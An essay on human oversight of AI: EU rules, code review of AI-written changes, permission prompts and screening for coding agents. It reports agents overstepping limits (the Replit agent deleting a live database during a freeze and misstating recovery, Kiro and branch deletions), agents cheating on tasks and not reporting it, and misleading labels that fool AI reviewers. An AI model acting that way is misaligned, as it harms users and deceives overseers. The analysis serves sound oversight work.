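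Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the risk is serious enough, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Support could include protected time, but the article doesn't specify how much, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

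Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that going ahead would have been too costly. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

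The same regulation relaxed a separate duty on training. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26's requirement for competent overseers is stricter, but applies only to high-risk systems.

These rules sensibly let the overseer override the system and place the duties on the organisations. But they don't stop an employer from disciplining an overseer who missed an error. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not the rejection of good outputs, even though a wrong override can deprive somebody of a job or a loan. Neither article requires organisations to measure how often overseers make either mistake.

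Making people aware of automation bias is also a modest aim, since teaching Skitka's students about it prevented only some of their errors. Some organisations may not even make their overseers aware of it. An article for IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reports that teams asked about their overseers' competence and authority tend to "point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough".

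### Green's criticism and the replies

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that rules like these wrongly assume people can do the oversight required, when the evidence shows they can't. Overseers accept bad recommendations, and some of their overrides make decisions worse. The policies also do harm, because the presence of a human makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. They create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a front-line worker gets the blame when the algorithm fails, instead of the agency that bought it or the company that sold it.

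Green considers improvements such as written reasons for overrides and finds them too limited to solve the problem. He proposes *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review these arguments, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

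One reply to Green is that oversight works under some conditions and fails under others. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that effective overseers need enough causal power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. The system's design, the person and the surroundings can each help or hinder them. Blame might strengthen an overseer's intentions, but it can't supply power or information. The reply therefore supports Green's complaint about who gets blamed but rejects his general pessimism.

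Gaube and colleagues reply by dividing oversight into three layers, so that the front-line worker has less to do alone. A radiologist might correct a single AI-written report, a developer might watch for declining accuracy over many reports, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to have the model retrained. The organisation is responsible for providing time, resources and clear responsibilities. Their most demanding standard for oversight requires people to catch the system's mistakes without adding too many of their own, so it counts both kinds of error. But this is a framework, and evidence that hospitals or agencies using it make fewer errors would be a stronger answer to Green.

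The two sides disagree less about what good oversight needs than about who must prove that it exists, and when. The worked example suggests why Green wants the proof first. Without an overseer, all 50 of the system's errors get through. An overseer with a d′ of 2 and equal penalties reduces the total, including wrong overrides, to about 40. An overseer with a d′ of 1, using the best available threshold, reduces it only to 49.9. An agency could give this second overseer full authority and a stop button and still prevent almost no errors, though it could then blame that person for them. A trial with planted errors would probably reveal how little the overseer helps before the agency adopted the system.

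Under Green's proposal, an agency whose overseers fail such a trial could not use their oversight to justify adopting the algorithm. This is safer only if people make better decisions without the algorithm than with it. Most of the judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's research did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so an agency should use the same trial to test how well its staff decide without the algorithm.

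## Human review of AI-written code

Software companies already rely on human oversight of AI every working day through code review, a procedure older than AI coding tools. A programmer proposes a change to shared code, and a colleague reads it and approves it, asks for amendments or rejects it. An approved change then *merges*, or joins the shared code. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve, *maintainers* decide what merges. When an AI has written the change, the reviewer is an overseer, who can err by merging a bad change (a wrong acceptance) or rejecting a good one (a wrong override). Asking for amendments can fix a flawed change but delays a sound one.

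In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company publishes before selling shares to the public. According to 金融界 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, an amended version states that Claude made over 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The Decoder had reported a figure of only eight times for the second quarter, so the two figures may be based on different ways of counting code. Even an eightfold increase would strain an ordinary review process. If colleagues spent 20 minutes a day reading one engineer's code in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take 2 hours 40 minutes, and 45 times as much would take 15 hours.

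Even the best AI models still write some code that a careful maintainer would reject. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a maintainer would accept an AI's change. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes the first version, for which more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what "mergeable" meant for those projects. A change has to work, include good tests, stay within the scope of the task and follow the project's standards. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines tests that the AI cannot see with criteria that a maintainer wrote. According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, the model scored 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in the company's comparison. The tasks are hard, so someone reviewing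 routine changes should see fewer bad ones.

Reviewers also have less information for judging a language model's code than a colleague's. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that people can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses, but a model's are uneven and partly random. Reviewers judge the code without seeing the model's reasoning, and they spread their effort without regard to risk.

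### Who answers for a bad merge

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones. Under *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, an AI may not sign a contribution. The person who submits it must review all the AI-written code, certify that the project may legally use it, and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

The submitter is the first overseer of AI-written code, and the maintainer who receives the patch (the proposed change) is the second. The *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* ask submitters to disclose their tools. The guidelines allow maintainers to treat an AI-written patch like any other, ask for extra testing, give it lower priority than human-written work or reject it. If the submitter can't explain and defend the code, the maintainer may reject it without a detailed review.

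The submitter is formally to blame for a bad patch, but the maintainer decides whether to merge it. The maintainer still bears some of the consequences, because a submitter may disappear after the merge and leave somebody else to fix the bug. The guidelines attach no penalty to rejecting a good patch, so by the threshold formula, maintainers in this position should reject on fairly slight suspicion.

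In a mailing-list debate about the guidelines, however, one kernel developer acknowledged that the community strongly disapproves of dismissing patches wholesale but still wanted maintainers to be able to reject suspected AI "slop" out of hand. Lorenzo Stoakes, another kernel developer, raised the worry about volume in an exchange with Theodore Ts'o (2025), complaining that "any idiot" could now send hundreds of patches that looked plausible at a glance.

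LLVM, a project that makes compilers and other programming tools, adopted a similar rule after what its developers describe as a rise in AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025. Under LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy*, contributors must read AI-written code before asking anyone else to read it, must be able to answer questions about it, and are "fully accountable" for it. AI agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval. The policy also forbids using AI on problems set aside for beginners, because newcomers who solve them may become the next maintainers.

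LLVM's policy lets maintainers reject an *extractive contribution*, one that takes more work to review than it is worth. Suppose that reviewing a change takes 45 minutes and that a good change saves the maintainers two hours. Reviewing saves time overall only if more than 37.5 per cent of such changes are good. If only one in five is good, the maintainers save time by rejecting them all unread. Rejecting the good ones is then a wrong override, even though the maintainers acted sensibly. A contributor can make review worthwhile by making the change smaller or easier to check, as LLVM advises.

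The kernel's rules for AI bug-hunting help the reviewer more than the sentence about full responsibility does. An AI assistant that finds what looks like a serious bug must try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers it, and must stop if the bug turns out not to be real. Otherwise it must write a fix, test it and state what it could not test. According to the documentation, these rules are needed because many unverified reports are invalid and waste too much of maintainers' time. A working reproducer makes the report more likely to be right and gives the maintainer a quick way to check it. In the model's terms, a reproducer lowers the base rate of error and raises discrimination, whereas shifting blame does neither directly.

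### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In early March 2026, four severe incidents hit Amazon's retail website in a week, and one locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours (Fortune, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had announced that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

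In a statement on the Financial Times report, Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, citing Business Insider, quotes Treadwell as promising "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail business, about 335 systems. Both accounts could be true if the friction applied to all changes to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

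The reported rule is still worth analysing, because other companies may well try it.

| | Answers for a bad merge | Answers for a good change rejected or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| **Linux kernel** | The submitter, though the maintainer may have to repair it | Nobody; the submitter loses the work |
| **LLVM** | The contributor, though the maintainer may have to repair it | Nobody; the contributor must justify the change again |
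| **Amazon, as reported** | Probably the senior engineer who signed, as well as the author | Probably nobody; the author waits |

The right-hand column is much the same in all three rows. The two errors, approving bad code and rejecting or delaying good code, also differ in how easily anyone discovers them. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector during one of Amazon's March outages, but no customer will report that a useful improvement waited three weeks for a senior engineer's review. A senior engineer who signs for other people's code therefore has good reason to delay anything doubtful. This is one of the few settings where the claim about blame looks plausible, since rejecting code is easy to defend and nobody runs the rejected version to see if it would have worked. But none of these organisations has published a count of good changes that its reviewers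 turned away, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

A sign-off might not have prevented the one incident that did involve AI. By Amazon's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was a commission error, and to catch it, a senior colleague who saw only the resulting change would have had to know that the wiki was out of date. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed user error and its own systems, which had let the error spread too far.

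### What is known about reviewers

In code review, engineers have mostly been accountable to their colleagues. *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025) compared how engineers respond to reviews of their code from peers and from a language model. In peer review, the team shared accountability for quality with the individual, and this worked like a social contract. Engineers answered only to their own professional standards when a language model reviewed their code.

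That study had an AI review people's code, so it doesn't directly show how people review an AI's code, but it suggests two possible effects. A reviewer may feel less obliged to read closely when the author isn't a colleague, which would lower discrimination. Engineers in the study also valued harmony with their peers, which presumably makes it unpleasant to reject a colleague's work. An AI has no feelings to hurt, so reviewers may have a lower threshold for rejecting its code.

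Merely knowing that an AI wrote the code may change a reviewer's judgement. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review Using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, showed programmers code changes presented as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. Reviewers treated the changes differently depending on the apparent author, even though code quality was held constant. The study was done before language models wrote much code, and attitudes have probably shifted since.

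LWN, a news site that covers the Linux kernel, reported that even the maintainer who had accepted one patch was surprised to learn it was written with a language model. The version of the kernel's rules published with kernel 7.0 asked for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the model. Disclosure like this helps maintainers if AI-written patches are wrong more often, or wrong in different ways. It could also lead them to put good patches at the bottom of the pile, which the guidelines explicitly permit. When Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel maintainers, submitted fixes for problems that an AI-assisted search had found, he told reviewers to verify everything independently before trusting any of it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

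Acceptance rates are easy to collect, but they don't measure how accurately reviewers judge code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 567 changes that people made with the coding tool Claude Code and submitted to 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8 per cent of the changes, and just over half of those merged needed no further revision. The maintainers could have reached that merge rate by judging every change correctly, or by merging dozens of bad changes and rejecting dozens of good ones.

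METR, which evaluates AI systems, has better measured what happens when code is accepted on test results alone (METR, 2026). It had maintainers judge changes by AI agents that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark. The maintainers would not have merged about half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. A reviewer who treated passing the tests as sufficient would have wrongly accepted that half. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism, so the proportion is probably lower now.

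If maintainers don't judge consistently, some of their rejections are wrong by their own standards, or at least by a colleague's. A company could estimate how many by having a second reviewer judge a random sample of rejected changes without knowing the first verdict. Wrong acceptances show up in time as bugs, outages and reversed changes, or sooner if the company plants errors in the changes it submits for review. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that flawed AI code is more likely to cause disruption where an organisation can't identify the developers who accept it uncritically. The same audit should cover developers who reject AI code uncritically, who are much harder to notice.

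### Forty changes and time to read ten

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer receives 40 AI-written changes a day, one in ten of them bad. The reviewer has time to read 10 carefully and glances at the other 30. The reviewer's d′ is 3 for careful reading and 1 for a glance. For the 80 bad and 720 good changes that arrive over 20 working days, the formulas for the best cutoff give the following results.

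| Penalties and reading | Bad changes merged (of 80) | Good changes rejected (of 720) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal penalties, any 10 a day read well | 62 | 4 |
| Bad merge costs 20 times as much, any 10 read well | 7 | 353 |
| Equal penalties, the 10 most suspicious read well | 40 | 4 |
| Equal penalties, all 40 read well | 18 | 9 |
| Bad merge costs 20 times as much, all 40 read well | 3 | 78 |

With equal penalties, about 57 of the 62 bad merges are changes that a reviewer only glanced at and did not find suspicious enough to reject.

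The company now makes the reviewer fully responsible for whatever merges, so a bad merge counts twenty times as much as a wrong rejection. Bad merges fall by 55, but the reviewer also rejects nearly half of the good work. The reviewer's threshold for rejecting code has fallen, but their ability to tell good code from bad is unchanged. If a manager then complains about the rejections, the penalty for a wrong rejection rises, and the numbers move back towards 62 and 4.

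Fear of blame might make the reviewer work harder, but only up to a point. If reading one change well takes half an hour, 10 take 5 hours and 40 take 20. The reviewer could also refuse to rule on changes they haven't read. Nobody could then accuse them of approving a bad change, but 600 changes would be waiting by the end of the month.

Responsibility can usefully encourage reviewers to choose better which changes to read. If the reviewer glances at all 40 changes and then reads the 10 that look most suspicious, bad merges fall from 62 to 40 with no extra reading and no extra wrong rejections. This estimate is a little generous because it treats the careful reading as independent of the glance. Choosing by possible damage would also help, and Amazon's reported focus on 335 critical systems is an example of this approach. But most of the improvement in the table comes from having time to read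 everything. Adding three reviewers would cut bad merges to 18 without changing who is responsible for them. Cutting the number of changes to a quarter would reduce bad merges to about 4, partly because only 20 bad changes would arrive in the month.

### AI reviewers

Few companies will hire three more reviewers for every one they have, so the obvious way to save money is to have another AI read the code first. That AI can read all 40 changes because working hours don't limit it, but it then becomes an overseer itself and makes both kinds of error.

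AI reviewers often reject correct code when they have only a description of what it should do. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models given a precise description and a correct program frequently misclassified the program as failing its requirements. A person then has to check and dismiss each false objection. If most objections are false, that person will probably start ignoring them, as crews do with an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason.

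Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how AI reviewers judge code when they rely on static analysers, which are programs that look for flaws in code without running it. Many companies pass these programs' findings to a language model. Liu and Gao took 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each made up of a function with a security flaw and its corrected version. They had language models judge each function with or without notes from an analyser. Some notes were true, while others contained a fabricated claim that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

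True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. False assurances reduced one model's detection of real flaws by 11 points compared with true notes about the same operations, and four of seven models tested later lost between 13 and 19 points. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

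The models resembled Skitka's students, who missed problems that the aid did not flag. A reviewer can use a warning to decide where to search, but one who believes an assurance that no search is needed has no reason to look for the check and discover that it is missing.

Liu and Gao fixed their hypotheses in advance and confirmed the pattern on the seven later models. They also accounted for models that already flag nearly every function, where a false warning can add few flags. The size of the effect varied between models, and all of them judged single functions in isolation. An agent that can run the code and explore the rest of the project might catch more.

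Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. The best instruction, which presented assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points at first but failed when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new data. A separate step worked better, in which the model checked each note against the code and then saw which notes had failed before it gave a verdict. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points without lowering it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

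The model did worse with a checklist in a small preliminary test on 30 pairs of functions. Working step by step without notes, it judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs. When Liu and Gao presented the analyser's facts as a list of obligations to work through, the number fell to 5 or 6, because the model called more functions safe once it had finished the list. Asking it to think again did not help either, since five of the seven verdicts it changed became false alarms about corrected functions.

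Other cues can mislead AI reviewers too. Liu and Gao describe research by Shahriar and colleagues, who added labels such as "marked SAFE" to code and found that all eight models were susceptible. The labels mainly changed how readily a model flagged code, and had less effect on how well it distinguished flawed code from sound code. An attacker can exploit this susceptibility. Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote misleading descriptions for code changes and refined them until 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities got past automated review systems. However, in a test with 100 samples, Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on the most advanced models.

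AI reviewers can still be useful, since even a mediocre one may be better than a glance. But a human reviewer who sees the AI's approval is in the same position as the model given the analyser's assurance. The approval may also be less reliable than it appears if similar models wrote and reviewed the code, because they could make the same mistake, as the Patriot batteries' radars did when they all reported the same false missile. LLVM allows AI review tools only if a person checks their comments before they appear. That rule addresses false objections but not problems the AI misses, because those produce no comment to check. A team with time to read only ten changes a day should probably include some that the AI reviewer has passed.

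## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI *agent* is a model with tools for running commands, sending messages or changing data. Programmers can usually reverse a bad code change after it merges, but some of an agent's actions are irreversible, such as emailing a customer or deleting the only copy of a database. The person in charge of an agent therefore has to decide when to review its actions as well as how to judge them.

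### Prompts, standing permissions, screening and interruption

The simplest arrangement is a *per-action prompt*, where the agent proposes an action and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records this as the default in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which could read files freely but needed approval to edit them or run commands. A user who tires of prompts can grant a *standing permission*, which approves a whole class of actions in advance. In *automatic screening*, another model checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The user can also interrupt the agent while it works.

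| | Time the user has | Can it prevent irreversible harm? |
|---|---|---|
| **Per-action prompt** | As long as the user likes, because the agent waits | Yes, if the user notices the danger |
| **Standing permission** | Plenty, but before the action exists | No, once the rule covers the action |
| **Automatic screening** | None, unless the screener hands the decision back | Yes, if the screener notices the danger |
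| **Interruption** | Perhaps a second or less for a fast command | Only if the user acts first |

Standing permissions are easy to make too broad. A rule that lets the agent run Python lets it do nearly anything, because a Python script can issue any other command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026, and many of those rules were this broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

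Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode screens the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, since version control can undo the edits. Riskier actions go through a quick check that errs towards blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The screening model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the user. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

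Users can't always tell which arrangement applies. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June of that year. With the setting on "Needs approval", Claude once created an email draft without asking, because an automatic reviewer had approved it and nobody had told the user. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser. An unwanted draft does little harm, but these users could be held responsible for decisions they were never asked to make.

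### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. The company's earlier account of auto mode gave the figure as 93 per cent. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. The rate alone doesn't show that, because most commands are safe and a perfect overseer would also approve nearly all of them.

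A controlled experiment is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The screening model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. Adding the testers' decisions to the model's would have stopped only 6 more.

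Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic did not report how often they refused safe commands, so it is unclear whether they became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones or less willing to refuse commands in general. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was about 0.8 if they refused 3 per cent of safe commands, the rate at which real users refuse prompts, but only about 0.2 if they refused 10 per cent.

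In an earlier test, Anthropic measured both kinds of error. The screener blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, all presumed harmless, and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. These rates give a d′ of about 3.6, though 52 cases is a small sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screener had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. The testers' planted commands were obviously dangerous, which probably made them easier for the screener to catch. Anthropic writes that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to the screener is "arguably a regression".

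Real users also have more to lose than the testers, who worked in a specially built environment with none of their own files at risk. But careful reading may still be a poor use of their time. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, that reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds, and that a careful reader catches half the dangerous ones. The reader would then spend about 111 hours reading for each dangerous command caught. That is far too long to protect a folder the user could restore in a minute, but it might be worthwhile for a company's only customer database.

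Many prompts also leave out what the user needs to know. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, calls them "a checkpoint, not a transfer of understanding", because users often can't realistically work out what a command will do in the time available. Lumbroso proposes that an agent record, for each important choice, what would have made it choose differently. For example, an agent deleting a branch (a separate line of work on the code) might write that it would have kept the branch if it had not already been merged, which the user can check in seconds.

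People examine an AI agent's plans far more critically than its individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, reports that users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. They may reject more plans because a plan concerns the part of the work they know best. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a change.

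### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

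That interpretation is almost certainly right in part. A user who approves every action can refuse the next one and has little need to interrupt, so someone who stops approving each action should interrupt more. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists the reasons Anthropic identified for the interruptions, and they were mostly practical, so the interruptions don't show that users are watching for danger. In 32 per cent of interruptions the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves.

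There is also a selection problem. People who dislike working with an agent presumably stop using it, so those who reach several hundred sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Others may never have wanted the default setting and only later got round to changing it.

Independent data suggest that users remain critical of the results. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, Claude Code users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how they were working. They interrupted the agent or objected to its work for 50.2 per cent of prompts, counting corrections sent after it had finished. But a correction sent after the turn comes too late to prevent an irreversible action.

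Giving up per-action prompts looks sensible for most coding. The testers' results suggest that users lose little protection, and they can undo most of what a coding agent does. When Claude classified actions on Anthropic's public API, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Giving up the prompts becomes over-trust when a user gives an agent access to something irreplaceable and counts on stopping it in time, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and a deletion can take less than one second.

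The agent could ask for approval only before irreversible actions. A typical session has about four turns of ten actions each. If 0.8 per cent of those 40 actions were irreversible, the user would see roughly one prompt every three sessions and might read it. This is difficult to implement because software has to recognise an irreversible action before it happens.

Agents can also stop on their own to ask for clarification. Anthropic reports that on the hardest tasks, Claude Code does this more than twice as often as users interrupt it. *SWE-chat* found that, across all its sessions, users interrupted more often than the agent asked, which it did in only 3.0 to 3.2 per cent of turns. Task difficulty may explain the difference, but overseers shouldn't assume that an agent will ask when it should.

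### Replit, Kiro and a request to tidy up

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to his posts at the time, he had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that he could not recover the data, but he tried and succeeded.

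Lemkin had asked to approve each action, but only in the conversation with the agent. The agent had access to the live database, and he complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. He had not been passive or too trusting before the deletion. No approval prompt appeared, so being more willing to refuse would not have helped him. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company announced that it would separate test databases from live ones and offer a planning-only mode for the agent.

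Amazon responded very differently to an incident that December. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at its cloud business, AWS, had let the company's Kiro agent fix a problem without intervening. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon said the interruption affected a single service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one region of mainland China. It denied that AI was the cause and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

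Amazon's explanation of "user error" is partly right, because a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake with an ordinary script. But the term covers several decisions. Someone granted the permissions, someone let the agent use them, and the agent chose deletion over a less drastic repair. Amazon has not published what the engineer saw before the deletion, so outsiders can't judge whether a careful person would have stopped it. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which corrects the organisation's procedure more than the engineer's judgement.

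Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, and its account of auto mode describes several entries. In one, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the job whose name matched most closely, which could have belonged to a colleague. Anthropic attributes such cases to an "overeager" model, not a careless user.

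Replit blamed the product, Amazon blamed the user, and Anthropic blamed the model. Their audiences may have influenced these explanations as much as the facts did. Masad was answering an angry customer in public, Amazon was disputing a newspaper report about a product it sells, and Anthropic was explaining why people needed its new screening feature.

### Capable agents and responsible users

Companies that sell agents encourage users to let them run unattended. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that permission prompts are a safe default but says they stop users from starting a large task and walking away. The August announcement promotes newer models as practical to leave running for hours. It also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This is good advice, but users have to remember it once the software has stopped prompting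 them.

Terms of service put more of the burden on the customer. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 require users to evaluate output before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's consumer terms of 2025 warn that an agent's actions may not turn out as the user intended, and tell users not to rely on them without checking for themselves. A customer can check a draft letter before sending it, but an agent's action may take effect before anyone can check it. Unless the product pauses before acting, the customer has accepted a duty they can't carry out.

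These terms mainly determine who bears a loss. They are unlikely to make many users more cautious, partly because few people read them. They also don't specify how likely an error has to be before it is worth stopping the agent, which depends on what the agent can access and how often that particular agent misbehaves.

### Cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs, or 62.8 per cent

AI agents vary widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure this. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked last, at 62.8 per cent. In one case, an agent that was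 supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

Suppose that an overseer with a d′ of 2 judges 1,000 finished runs from each model and accepts or rejects each run as a whole. The formulas for the best cutoff give these results:

| Cheating rate | Equal penalties: cheats accepted | Equal penalties: honest runs rejected | Accepting a cheat costs 20 times as much: cheats accepted | Accepting a cheat costs 20 times as much: honest runs rejected |
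|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 7 of 8 | 0.3 of 992 | 4 of 8 | 28 of 992 |
| 8.0% | 47 of 80 | 12 of 920 | 8 of 80 | 216 of 920 |
| 62.8% | 65 of 628 | 86 of 372 | 2 of 628 | 289 of 372 |

With equal penalties for both kinds of error, an overseer who lets through nearly every cheat by the model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs is as sensible as one who catches nine in ten by the model that cheats in 62.8 per cent. The danger is in switching models without adjusting the cutoff. An overseer who kept the cutoff suited to the 0.8 per cent model would accept about 578 of the other model's 628 cheats. One who kept the cutoff suited to the 62.8 per cent model would reject about 228 of the other's 992 honest runs. General advice on how far to trust AI agents is therefore poor guidance, because the right amount of suspicion depends on the model.

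Prompting the overseer to approve every action makes bad actions even harder to detect. If each cheating run contains one bad action in 40, even the worst model's base rate falls to 1.6 per cent per prompt. With equal penalties and the same d′, the overseer catches only about one bad action in seven. Reviewing a whole plan or a finished run concentrates the bad actions into fewer decisions, but reviewing a finished run is too late to prevent anything irreversible.

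Gray Swan's 25 scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so its rates are not forecasts of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The rates also carry considerable uncertainty. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found different rates when it ran each of several models 475 times on hacking exercises. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the models would not admit to cheating afterwards, so asking an agent whether it cheated is a weak check.

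The base rate can also change during oversight. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. With equal penalties, that increase lowers β from 49 to about 1.3, so an overseer who finds one agent cheating should become much more suspicious of its neighbours. Rejecting the cheat isn't enough to stop it spreading, because most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

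### Wrong refusals and abandoned agents

People publicise harmful approvals much more than needless refusals. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified reports from users, 17.2 per cent of them about destructive actions and 3.4 per cent about severe harm. Neither collection covers people who stopped an agent that was working properly, and those people may never find out that it was.

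The best available evidence on wrong refusals concerns the automatic screener, which wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. If that rate applies to every action in a session of 40, there is a 15 per cent chance of at least one wrong block. The software company Gusto found that about 10 per cent of its sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the screener is effective without slowing legitimate tasks, but wrong blocks could account for all the blocks Gusto found.

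Most of these errors do little harm, because the agent is told why it was blocked and usually finds another way, so a low threshold for blocking is reasonable for the screener. The same refusal from a person does more harm if the agent has already waited an hour for it while its user was at lunch.

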